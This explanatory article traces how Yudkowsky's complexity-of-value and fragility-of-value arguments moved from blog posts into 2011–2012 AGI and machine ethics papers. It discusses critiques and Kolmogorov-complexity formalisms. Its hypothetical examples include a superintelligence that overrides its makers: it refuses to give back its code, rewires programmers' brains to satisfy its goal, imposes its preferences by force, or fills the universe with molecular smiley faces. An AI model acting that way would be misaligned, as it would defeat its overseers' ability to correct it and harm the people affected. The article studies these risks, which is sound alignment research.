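# Complexity of Value in Academic Papers, 2011–2012: How a Blog Argument Was Restated for AGI and Machine Ethics Researchers

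## The blog claims and the academic fields they were brought to

Complexity of value is the claim that what people value has no short exact description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), argued for it in the late 2000s, mostly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He added a second claim, fragility of value, which says that leaving out a small part of human values can destroy most of the worth of the result. He was concerned about a machine powerful enough to shape the future according to its own goals. In 2011 he restated the argument for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can learn and act across the range of tasks people can. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, his colleagues at the non-profit Singularity Institute, brought it to machine ethics, the academic field that studies how to make machines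 act ethically.

### Utility functions and terminal values

Both claims concern what an agent is trying to bring about. One standard way to represent this is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take the train to see her sister, and a day with her sister is worth 10 to her, a day at home 4, and a day stuck at the station 1. If the train has an 80% chance of running, going is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 on average, so she goes. If the chance is 30%, going is worth 3.7, so she stays home. In general, the agent picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to *o* and U(*o*) is the number given to *o*.

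A woman wants a ticket only because it gets her to her sister, but she wants her sister's company for its own sake. Philosophers call things wanted for their own sake terminal values. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* page describes terminal values as the human equivalent of a utility function. The match is loose because people's preferences are often inconsistent, so no single utility function fits them.

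People get by without writing the numbers down, but a programmer who wants a machine to act for the woman has to put something in their place. Suppose the programmer chooses the number of hours the two sisters spend in the same room. A machine of modest ability would book more trains, but a much more capable one might find that it can get a higher score by locking the sisters in a room together.

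### "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky stated the two claims briefly in a post titled "Value is Fragile", published on 29 January 2009. Its main thesis is that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, including what he called metamorals, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

On the LessWrong Wiki, contributors express the complexity claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. On this view, human values are closer to the coin tosses than to the alternating string, though they are not random. The supporting argument is evolutionary. The desire to survive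 explains many human actions, and so describes them compactly, but people want other things too. Natural selection gave humans a collection of separate drives, which keep operating whether or not they still help humans reproduce. There is therefore no reason to expect the drives to reduce to one another, or to any single thing.

For fragility Yudkowsky offered imagined minds, each with nearly all of human value and one piece missing:

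- A mind without boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that valued good feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither.
- A mind that valued everything except conscious experience would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he was unsure whether this last case is possible.

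He said that more than one possible omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. The wiki's contributors compare this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they wanted.

Yudkowsky argued that a mind could succeed in the world without human boredom, even though boredom is useful. He drew on a standard problem in AI, how to divide effort between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. A machine that maximizes a fixed quantity will explore only as much as helps it do so, he said, and then spend nearly all its time on the best option. In his view, the human taste for a steady supply of novelty is a particular product of evolution, and efficiency alone does not lead to it. He told readers who would welcome a future of strange alien minds that the wish for variety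 and wonder is itself a human value, which a machine that only maximizes paperclips would not have.

The post left out most of the argument. Yudkowsky told his readers that the conclusion rested on about three quarters of everything he had written for the blog, and that he would assume they had read it. Even readers who had done so were divided. Robin Hanson, the economist who blogged alongside him, replied that he had considered all the posts and still disagreed. Wei Dai, a regular commenter, thought the danger depended on a single AI coming to dominate the future, and that many human values would survive without special effort if none did. Another reader complained that nobody could assess a claim about what most possible goals lead to without first specifying how to list the goals and sample from them. The complaint was fair, and someone new to the blog had no single text in which to look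 for an answer.

### Why orthogonality is a separate claim

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out under that name in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Readers easily confuse it with the complexity and fragility of value, but it concerns which minds are possible and has no bearing on how hard good goals are to write down.

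Orthogonality, complexity and fragility are separate claims. If pleasure were the only thing worth having, the right goal would take a few lines to state, but orthogonality could still be true, since a brilliant machine might care about paperclips instead. If human values were as intricate as Yudkowsky says but every sufficiently intelligent mind came to share them, complexity would be true but would hardly matter, because nobody would have to write the values down. Fragility does not follow from complexity, because values could be very complex and still tolerate omissions, so that a machine with nine tenths of them produced a future nine tenths as good. The phone number analogy illustrates the opposite view but is not an argument for it.

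The LessWrong Wiki contributors infer from orthogonality and complexity together that a "random AGI" is very unlikely to maximize human values. That is right if someone draws the machine's goals at random, which no programmer intends to do. If a careful programmer tries to write down good goals and gets most of them right, the argument has to rely on fragility.

### The AGI researchers and the machine ethicists

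Researchers who wanted to build general intelligence began holding an annual AGI conference in 2008, when most AI research aimed at narrow tasks. They were mainly system builders with designs for whole minds. The first proceedings, edited by Pei Wang, Ben Goertzel and Stan Franklin, included Steve Omohundro's argument that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, so risk was not a new subject for this audience.

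Before the AGI-11 paper, at least one prominent member of the AGI community had already heard and rejected a version of Yudkowsky's argument about values. In October 2010, Goertzel reconstructed the Singularity Institute's reasoning in his own words in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. As he put it, an advanced AGI without a provably "Friendly" design (Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI whose effects on the world are good) would probably race past human intelligence. Its design would then probably be among the vast majority that do not fit the "complex, fragile human value system". Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense given the premises, but he rejected the premises.

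Machine ethics drew on both computer science and philosophy. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) describe a boom in the field over the preceding decade. They cite early papers by the philosopher James Moor, by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, and by Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit. The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, co-edited the papers of a 2005 symposium on machine ethics. Wallach and Allen published a book on the subject, *Moral Machines*, in 2009.

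Wallach, Allen and Smit divided the field's methods into top-down and bottom-up. For example, a care robot might have to decide how often to remind a patient to take her medicine. A top-down designer would pick a moral theory or a set of rules, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, and program the robot to apply it. A bottom-up designer would have the robot learn from cases, or would breed successive generations of programs and keep those that behave best. Some researchers supported hybrids of the two. Most people in the field agreed that Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics were an inadequate basis, but they agreed on little about what should replace them. They also disagreed about whether a machine should make and justify explicit moral judgments or simply do its intended job safely.

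If Yudkowsky was right about complexity, a top-down designer had to write far more than any existing theory contains. A bottom-up designer avoids writing the values out, but depends on the cases covering everything that matters and on the lessons holding in situations the machine has never met. A machine ethicist could answer that morality is only a part of what people value, and the wiki's contributors concede that it is coherent to hold that the morally relevant values form a manageable subset of the whole. That subset may well be enough for a reminder robot, but it is much less clear that it would be enough for a machine that decides what the whole future looks like.

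### The Singularity Institute and its reasons for publishing

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965 for what would happen if machines became smart enough to improve themselves and so left human intelligence far behind.

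The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan*, dated August 2011, lists public-facing research first among the priorities for 2011 and 2012. The stated reasons are that this research would directly advance the institute's mission and improve its credibility, which would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers. Elsewhere, the plan puts "public-facing academic deliverables" under the strategy for gathering people and resources, and treats solving open problems in Friendly AI as a separate strategy. The institute seems to have expected its academic papers to gain an audience for the ideas more than to develop them.

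The Singularity Institute's staff were unsure even about publishing in journals. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (December 2011), Muehlhauser recalled that in March, before he had joined even as an intern, he had urged the institute to publish in mainstream journals. He had argued that donors would take it more seriously, it would look more credible, its staff would spend less time answering the same questions, and other researchers might understand the problems and help to solve them. A month later he had largely changed his mind. He said that more people read blog posts and preprints than journals, that much of the work on a journal article is polishing done after acceptance, that reviewers are averse to ideas that sound strange, and that publication takes between four months and two years. He concluded that most of the institute's output should be blog posts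 and working papers, with journal versions only where they took little extra work. He also estimated that 30 to 40 papers were conceptually complete and only needed someone to write them.

### First attempts, 2009–2010

People connected with the institute had already written for machine ethicists. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, a paper given at a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo in October 2009, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton argued that the field's designs relied on four assumptions that would fail for a machine far more intelligent than people.

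| What machine ethicists assumed | What changes with superintelligence |
|---|---|
| People design the machine, and it cannot alter its own architecture. | It needs goals that it would not itself want to rewrite. |
| People are more powerful than the machine, so incentives can keep it cooperative. | It may be able to impose its preferences by force, so it must want what people want for its own sake. |
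| Engineers can test the machine in conditions close to those it will work in. | Its knowledge, abilities and incentives keep changing, so motives that looked harmless in tests may later cause a catastrophe. |
| Development goes in small steps, with people supervising throughout. | A sudden jump in intelligence could leave it free to act on whatever goals it has at that moment. |

Shulman and colleagues borrowed a contrast from the writer Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine follows rules of the form "in this situation, do that", while a choice machine has a utility function over outcomes and works out how to score highly on it. Fixed rules work well while the machine's surroundings stay as the designer expected. Since a superintelligence would move beyond those surroundings, the three concluded that it would have to be close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect humanity's.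 They added that people have little insight into what causes their own moral intuitions, which makes it hard to give a machine those values. In their three-page argument, they did not say how complex human values are.

At the same conference, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton looked at theories that judge actions by their outcomes in *Which consequentialism?* (2009). They pointed out that such theories leave many details open and that intuitions conflict about how to settle them. They suggested that machine ethics could not fully succeed without drawing on moral psychology.

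Fox and Shulman, in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), argued against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good of its own accord. They considered whether it might treat people well because doing so served its other goals, because it had acquired a lasting disposition to be kind, or because it valued human welfare in itself, and found none of these likely without deliberate design. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarizes a talk in which Fox argued that people behave well for instrumental reasons when others can monitor, punish and reward them, and that people may be unable to do any of that to a superintelligence. Fox and Shulman's argument is close to the orthogonality thesis, and it leaves open how hard the right goals are to specify.

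Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) presented Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of the same name to machine ethicists. Instead of choosing a moral theory, designers would build a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have. Tarleton acknowledged that parts of the idea remained underspecified.

### The texts of 2011 and 2012

- **August 2011.** Yudkowsky's paper for AGI-11, the fourth AGI conference, which the institute also issued as *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.
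- **18 November 2011.** The abstract of a chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm (2011), *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, on the blog of a planned book, *Singularity Hypotheses*.
- **26 February 2012.** A revised version of the chapter, which the authors had opened to comments from LessWrong readers under the heading *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*.
- **2012.** The finished chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, in which an all-powerful "Golem Genie" enforces whatever moral theory it receives. Springer published the book, and James Moor was one of its four editors.

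## The 2011 conference paper and its argument

### Two versions of one paper

AGI-11 met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. According to the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks 2011), the conference accepted 28 of 103 submissions as full papers and another 26, including Yudkowsky's, as short papers. Goertzel, who had rejected the Singularity Institute's reasoning the year before, was on the organizing committee, and Wendell Wallach, co-author of *Moral Machines*, was on the program committee. The proceedings also include two short papers by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose proposal Yudkowsky criticizes in his paper, and a full paper by Mark Waser titled "Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than 'Friendly AI'".

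Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) fills six pages in the proceedings, with a note that it is a much-shortened form of a longer paper on the institute's website, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. Only the longer paper's title makes a claim, and it is a strong one, since "required" rules out every other route to a good future. Yudkowsky is more careful in the abstract of the short version. He writes that people new to the problem of Friendly AI tend either to propose a simple design they think will work, or to reply that constraining what we create is undesirable or unnecessary. He then presents "some of the reasoning" for thinking the problem is solvable but not simple, and calls detailed learning of human values "a wise strategy".

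In an earlier blog post, *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky described meeting many people who claimed to know the "amazingly simple utility function" that would make a superintelligence turn out well. He mostly answers them in the six-page conference paper. He replies to people who object to constraint in one sentence near the end, and he doesn't mention boredom, a leading example in the 2009 blog post. In the longer version he develops that reply into an argument centered on the human taste for novelty.

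Across the two versions the argument runs as follows:

1. A computer runs the code it has. Nobody inside it reads the code charitably and corrects it.
2. A capable machine will normally keep the goal it starts with, including a bad one.
3. The things people value have no simple boundary that a programmer could write down, and a machine may not learn the boundary from examples.
4. A goal that leaves out one value is not neutral towards it, so a powerful machine may destroy what its designers forgot to mention.
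5. Researchers who want to leave AIs free are relying on values of their own, which most possible AIs would lack.
6. Designers should therefore have the AI learn human values in detail, and then refine those values by reflection.

### Code has no sympathetic reader

Yudkowsky opens with an anecdote from a website that collects programmers' stories. A beginning student asked for help with a program that was meant to calculate the cost of some apples and carrots but always printed zeros. The student had put the lines that print the results above the lines that calculate them. When his helper pointed this out, the student replied that the right solution was logical and that the computer should reorder the instructions.

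For 3 apples at $2 each and 4 carrots at $5 each, the program should print $26, but it prints 0 because its lines are in the wrong order. Reordering them would not be enough to fix the version in the AGI-11 proceedings, because its last line adds the number of carrots to their price instead of multiplying them, which would give $15. The same program in Yudkowsky's earlier blog post *Ghosts in the Machine* has the multiplication sign. A reader who notices the plus sign knows what the line should be, but a computer running the program would still add the two numbers.

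In the blog post, Yudkowsky attributes the student's reply to an instinct to imagine programming an AI as telling a person what to do, as if a little ghost inside the machine received the instructions. In the paper, he says it is wrong even to think of the AI as perfectly obedient to its code, because the AI "simply is the code". He supports this claim only with an example. Few people who write software would dispute it for a goal that a programmer types in.

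People can make the same mistake with a wish as with a program. The popular web page *Value is complex and fragile* has a story about the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever its owner asks for. The owner asks for his mother to be out of a building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body away from the building's center. He uses the device's Regret Button to roll back time, then asks for her to be out without the building blowing up. This time she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A dozen attempts later, he is asking for her to be sitting comfortably in the next chair, with no physical or mental damage.

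A firefighter who heard the first wish would never consider blowing up the building. People looking for a plan mostly think of ones they would find acceptable, so they rarely notice how much a short request leaves unsaid. This plausibly explains why a one-line goal looks complete to the person who proposes it, though a story cannot prove it.

### Why a capable machine would keep a bad goal

Some people expect that a machine much more intelligent than its makers would abandon any goal they gave it. Yudkowsky quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Singularity is Near* (2005) that no purely technical strategy could make such machines safe, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser one devised. Kurzweil thought the best people could do was foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that future machines would reflect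 those values.

Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want to kill people and can predict what the pill will do. A machine deciding whether to replace its utility function U with another one, V, is in the same position, because it has only U to judge by. If it switched, it would choose the actions that score best on V. It expects those to score no better on U, and usually worse, than the actions it would choose if it kept U, so it keeps U.

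Yudkowsky calls this a folk theorem, a result that people in a field accept without a standard proof, and he limits it to "ordinary circumstances". Some limit is needed, because if a kidnapper promised to free a thousand hostages once Gandhi took the pill, Gandhi might have reason to take it even by his present values. In the first paper of the same proceedings, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring ask whether several kinds of learning agent would alter their own code to their own detriment. They offer arguments rather than proofs, which they say would need much more formalism and space.

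Yudkowsky at first treats the stability of goals as good news, because programmers who can build a machine with a known goal can expect it to keep that goal as it improves itself. He compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its exact moves but could tell from the code that it would steer the board towards a win. But a machine with a bad goal would be just as stable, and would not hand its code back even if people disliked the consequences.

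One remedy is to have the machine check whether its code does what the programmers meant. Yudkowsky thinks this is an extremely good idea, but shows how a crude version could fail. A machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might score highest by rewiring their brains with nanotechnology, since no change to the code would satisfy them as much. An instruction to "Do What I Mean" is also code that programmers can get wrong.

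### Smiling faces and the boundary of happiness

In 2001 Hibbard had proposed a two-stage design. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence whose goal was smiles would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, and Hibbard protested that a machine that capable would never be fooled by them. Yudkowsky had already written about the exchange in a blog post, *Magical Categories*.

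In the paper, Yudkowsky looks at how the machine would learn the concept. Its camera shows it a smiling man, a cat, a frowning woman, a smiling woman and a snow-topped mountain, and its trainers mark the smiling man and the smiling woman as positive. He advises giving the learned concept a meaningless label such as G0034, because people who label it "happiness" will tend to assume that it is happiness. Even after a million examples, the simplest rule that fits them may include a tiny molecular face if the trainers never showed the machine one. The machine might be able to tell such a face from a person's and still have a goal that treats both as positive. Even if the rule excluded every miniature face and every tiny smiling doll, the best future by that rule would be one with as many smiling human faces as the available matter could make.

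Yudkowsky draws out three difficulties:

- A smile usually goes with a good outcome in ordinary life, but it may stop doing so once something powerful sets out to produce smiles.
- Happiness itself has no mathematically simple boundary that separates the physical states people value from, say, tiny pleasure centers under endless stimulation.
- Examples from present-day Earth, or from researchers' imaginations, may not be enough to teach a machine how to judge the new cases that a superintelligence would come up with.

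Saying that happiness has no simple boundary applies the complexity claim to a single value. Yudkowsky asserts this in the six-page paper without giving the evolutionary argument for it or mentioning Kolmogorov complexity. His smiley faces illustrate only the other two difficulties, which he states more cautiously. He writes that the learned rule "may not exclude" every molecular face, and that it is "questionable" whether examples would be enough.

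### Leaving one value out

Yudkowsky then supposes that programmers have solved the boundary problem. He imagines that they have an exact description of every item on a long list of terminal values by the philosopher William Frankena, and know how much each one counts. He still doubts that it would be wise to give the list to a superintelligence, because nobody has said that it is complete, and pursuing a goal can affect things the goal does not mention. Deep Blue's goal did not mention the number of pieces on black squares, but that number kept changing as it played, and often fell. Similarly, a machine that valued only life and happiness might create the largest number of living, happy brains by rewiring them so that they no longer needed freedom.

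The chess comparison is good support for the modest conclusion that a value the designers leave out is at risk, but it does not show how much would be lost. To address that, Yudkowsky uses the analogy of a phone number with one wrong digit, and writes that a utility function that is 90% complete or accurate "may not produce 90% of the utility". This is a much weaker claim than the one in *Value is Fragile*, where he said that a future without detailed human values would hold almost nothing of worth.

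How much harm a mistake does depends on how the values combine. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and achievement, for a person who cares about both but slightly more about achievement. The two values might add, so that the future is worth 0.4 × pleasure + 0.6 × achievement. Or they might multiply, so that it is worth pleasure^0.4 × achievement^0.6, and a future lacking either one is worth nothing. Now suppose the designers either accidentally swapped the two weights or left achievement out. The table shows how much the resulting future is worth to the person, as a share of the best possible future.

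| | Weights swapped | Achievement left out |
|---|---|---|
| Values add up | 67% | 67% |
| Values multiply | 92% | 0% |

If the values add up, the machine puts everything into pleasure whether its weights are swapped or achievement is missing from its goal, which is worth 40 to the person out of a possible 60. If they multiply, a machine with swapped weights divides the resources 60 to 40 between pleasure and achievement when the person would want 40 to 60, which is a small loss. But a machine without achievement in its goal produces none of it, and the whole future is worth nothing. So the strong form of fragility holds only if the missing value is one without which the others lose their worth. The phone number analogy assumes this, since nine correct digits are useless without the tenth.

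### The boredom example and its critics

Yudkowsky's best candidate for a value of that kind is boredom. In an interview, he gave a larger-scale version of his 2009 example. An AI with every human value except boredom takes the stars apart for raw materials and builds civilizations of minds. These minds all have the most exciting experience possible over and over, though people would think it well worth having once.

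When the AGI-11 papers went online in 2011, LessWrong readers argued about whether a machine without built-in boredom would settle into repetition. The objection was that boredom is useful for almost any goal, because an agent that gets stuck doing the same thing will usually fail to get what it is after. Practically every goal-directed system would therefore develop boredom as a means, without anyone programming it in. For example, an agent that mines gold would never tire of digging holes, but it would get bored with scientific research that brought in no gold. The objector also doubted that such an agent would soon finish exploring. Expanding through a galaxy is useful for almost any goal, and learning to do it well would take a very long time because the experiments are so large.

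Yudkowsky had replied to the same objection when it came up over the interview. He repeated that the mathematics of exploring and exploiting does not produce anything like human boredom, and referred readers to an earlier post, *In Praise of Boredom*. There he explained that evolution's useful policies became things people want for their own sake, which is why sex is still fun with birth control.

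A rough calculation shows how human boredom differs from efficient exploring. Suppose an agent has a million turns and a hundred activities to choose from, and needs a hundred tries to find out how good each activity is. Exploring takes 10,000 turns, or 1% of the total. After that the agent has nothing left to learn and does best by repeating the top activity for the rest of its turns. For most people, though, the thousandth repetition is worth less than the first, even when they know exactly what to expect. With millions of activities, exploring would last much longer, as the objector said, but the agent would only seek variety that helps with its goal. The gold miner would try many ways of digging but no new kinds of music.

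The objector was right that a machine without human boredom need not be stuck in a loop from the start, and Yudkowsky was right that it would vary its behavior as a means to something else. One reply to Yudkowsky was that only the machine's behavior matters, not whether it feels bored. This reply does little to settle the disagreement, because once the machine had finished learning, it would also behave differently from one with human boredom.

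Other readers questioned the repeated moment itself. One asked whether there is a single best moment, whether an AI could be sure it had found it, and why it would be the most exciting moment rather than the happiest or most heroic. Another suggested that it would be the moment that scores highest on every value except novelty. That would make the future less bleak, since the moment would have to be rich in friendship, discovery and everything else people care about. People disagree about whether a trillion copies of it are worth much more than one. Someone who thinks a second identical happy life adds as much as the first would call this future wonderful. The example works for readers who already feel that copies add little, which is probably most of them.

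### Researchers who would leave AIs free

In the longer version, Yudkowsky addresses the AGI researchers who dislike the idea of giving an AI "our values". Many of them want future beings to follow their own desires and realize their own potential. He admits that the idea sounds to them like a ruling that every civilization in the galaxy must consist of squishy creatures with ten fingers.

His answer, much as in the 2009 post, is that the wish to respect other beings is itself one of the researcher's values. Natural selection has no such wish, so old elephants starve and gazelles die in agony. Most randomly drawn utility functions would also lack it, and would place no value on novelty or diversity. A researcher who takes a hands-off approach would therefore probably get a galaxy full of paperclips, or something else the researcher would find just as pointless. This gives someone with cosmopolitan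 values their own reasons to make sure that the AI has those values too.

This argument works well against a researcher who says that an AI should want whatever it likes but expects it to want something interesting. It would not persuade somebody who really would not mind the paperclips. It also depends on the claim about most utility functions, which paperclips only illustrate, and on the designers leaving the AI's goals close to chance. One LessWrong reader discussing the passage thought that any self-modifying AI would tend towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which its general principles and particular judgments agree. It might well do so, but an AI whose views about paperclips all agreed would still care about paperclips.

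Another reader had suggested a milder wording of the 2009 thesis, in which a future without human morals would look alien and arbitrary even to someone with a cosmopolitan outlook. AIs would seem more arbitrary than evolved aliens, who would at least have been shaped by natural selection, as people were. This version allows for differences of degree, whereas Yudkowsky's wording puts every future without human values in the same class.

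A commenter on the LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* denied that caring about others has to be so exact. Most people who wanted to help someone, the commenter wrote, would consult that person, notice that they did not want to be murdered, and so not murder them. The commenter had in mind humans trying to be kind to a weaker species that could communicate with them and that they had no reason to kill. If that is right, an AI with a rough wish to help could ask people about whatever its designers forgot. But Yudkowsky's example of the rewired programmers suggests that a powerful machine could change people's answers. The designers would therefore also have to make the machine want to leave people's wishes as they are.

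### If humans are too different from one another

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to differences between people. He thinks readers of Yudkowsky easily conclude that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function tends to produce a worthless or horrible future. But people's values also differ slightly, so if a small error is enough to ruin the future, a future built exactly to one person's values could be close to worthless for someone else. Yudkowsky draws the line between human values and all others, but the reasoning about small errors doesn't justify that choice.

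Carlsmith connects the worry with two ideas from the same circle of writers. "Extremal Goodhart" refers to a measure that works well in ordinary conditions but fails at extremes, as smiles do in Hibbard's design. "The tails come apart" means that two things that usually go together can separate in the most extreme cases. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest person in the world is not the best player. Similarly, two people who have agreed about nearly every choice in their lives might disagree completely about which possible future is best.

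Suppose two people both say they value happiness, but one believes that a computer simulation of a mind has experiences and the other believes it has none. In ordinary life this disagreement hardly ever affects what they do. If a machine filled the galaxy with happy simulated minds, the first person would consider the result a paradise, while the second would think nobody was there.

How bad this is depends on how people differ. In the table above, two people who care about the same things with different weights lose between 8% and 33% when a machine follows the other's values. Most people care at least a little about pleasure, friendship, novelty and achievement, which favors this milder result. Disagreement about what counts as a mind is more like leaving a value out. Carlsmith's worry can also count against the idea that value is fragile, because anyone who is confident that a decent stranger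 with total power would produce a good future has a reason to think that value can survive some errors.

### Learning values and refining them

Yudkowsky's own proposal has three parts. To ensure a good outcome, it relies on a utility function that stays stable while the AI modifies itself. The AI learns the complete set of human values, partly from training examples, partly by reasoning about what causes human thoughts, and perhaps eventually by inspecting human brains. It then works those values towards reflective equilibrium, a term he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, because people's current values are neither coherent nor consistent and include some that people would rather remove or soften. A commenter on the 2009 post gave the example that people are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and wrote that most of the blog's readers would prefer to do away with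 this.

In the short version, Yudkowsky also uses reflection to answer the objection that inheriting human values would constrain future intelligences. He says the aim is not to bind them all to the present form of humankind, and that this much inheritance is needed "even just" to keep the galaxy from filling up with molecular smiley faces.

He reaches the proposal by elimination. After finding problems with short goals, training an AI to recognize smiles, and long lists of values, he calls detailed learning the most promising avenue, though he says it is too early to narrow the options much. This gives the proposal limited support, because some of the same problems apply to it. Someone still has to write the code that determines what counts as evidence about human values and as a legitimate refinement of them, and the machine will not correct mistakes in that code by working out what the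 programmer meant.

Different people might also reach different conclusions after reflection. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, examines whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would accurately understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. Forethought reasons that if they would, the future might well be mostly great even under a single global dictator. If they would not, an AI that had learned everyone's values perfectly would still need a rule for whose reflection to follow.

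## What was put into formulas and what was not

Yudkowsky argues entirely in prose in his 2011 conference paper, as do Muehlhauser and Helm in their 2012 chapter. Nobody proved in those years that human values are complex or fragile. The equations at AGI-11 came from other speakers, who worked on how a machine could learn what to value and how it might cheat. Mathematical models of fragility came later, and their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

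### The shortest description of human values

Kolmogorov complexity has an exact definition, which can make the complexity claim look more mathematical than it is. Take a fixed computer M. The complexity of a string *x* is

K(*x*) = min { |*p*| : M(*p*) = *x* }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits, |*p*|, of the shortest program *p* that makes a universal computer M print *x* and stop. Switching to another universal computer changes this length by at most a constant, because a translator between the two has a fixed length whatever *x* is. Most strings are complex. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(*n*−20) programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. A record of a million coin tosses therefore almost certainly has no short program.

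To say that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, someone first has to encode them as a string V, such as a table that gives each possible future a number. Whoever writes the table must decide whose values to record, whether to record them before or after reflection, and how finely to describe the futures. Different choices produce different strings, and nobody has agreed on one.

A program for V must also reproduce every entry exactly, including entries that reflect a passing mood. If a man likes his tea slightly better on Tuesdays for no reason, the program needs extra bits to encode that. Values could therefore be complex in the strict sense just because they are noisy, even if a short program got nearly every entry right. A large K would mean little unless we also knew whether nearly right is good enough, which is the question of fragility.

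Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts that machines should have a utility function. Ethicists have proved that no moral ranking can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions, and he traces these results to independent objectives that people cannot reduce to one another. A programmer could still choose a function that breaks one of the conditions, but K would then measure that choice, which other people might reject.

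Even if everyone agreed on V, no general method would find its complexity. If a program could compute K for any string, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

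Compressing V into a one-megabyte program would put an upper limit of one megabyte on K(V). The complexity claim needs a lower limit, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms can prove lower limits for particular strings only up to some fixed size. A short formula that captured human values would refute the claim, but no proof could establish a lower limit above that size. The claim's supporters have to rely on the evolutionary argument and on the fact that no one has yet found a short formula.

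It is also unclear how much complexity the claim requires. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 775 megabytes. That is a rough upper limit on the information natural selection could have put into our genes, though upbringing and culture add more. A description of human values might take a few pages or hundreds of megabytes, and either would be complex compared with a one-line goal.

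For a programmer, the more useful quantity is K(V | D), the length of the shortest program that prints V when it can also read some data D. The text of a newspaper is hard to compress, but a program that can read a copy needs only the copy's location. Human values may likewise take a long program to write out in full, but only a short one if the machine can observe people. Yudkowsky's own proposal, that an AI learn human values in detail, depends on something like this.

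### Learning what to value

In a paper for the 2012 AGI conference, Hibbard counted three AGI-11 papers that used the mathematics of rational agents: two by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value". They drew on Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI, in which an agent considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the best expected result. Program length here measures the complexity of the environment, not of the agent's values.

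Hibbard also describes a 2009 analysis in which Jürgen Schmidhuber concluded that agents able to rewrite their own code would not change their utility function in any way that conflicts with the current one. So by 2011, one step of Yudkowsky's argument, which he illustrated with the example of Gandhi and the pill, had mathematical support.

Dewey starts from reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to collect as much of a reward signal as it can. Since people's goals are not the same as maximizing a reward signal, he argues, AGIs of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to them. Giving the machine a fixed utility function avoids the reward signal, but then somebody has to write the function. Dewey's value learner starts instead with a pool of candidate utility functions. In slightly simplified notation, it picks the action *a* with the largest

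Σ_*h* P₁(*h* | *a*) × Σ_*U* P₂(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is a complete history of what the machine does and observes, and P₁ is the probability that *a* leads to it. P₂ is the probability that *U* is the right utility function, given that history. The inner sum averages how good the history is according to each candidate function, weighted by how likely that function is to be right.

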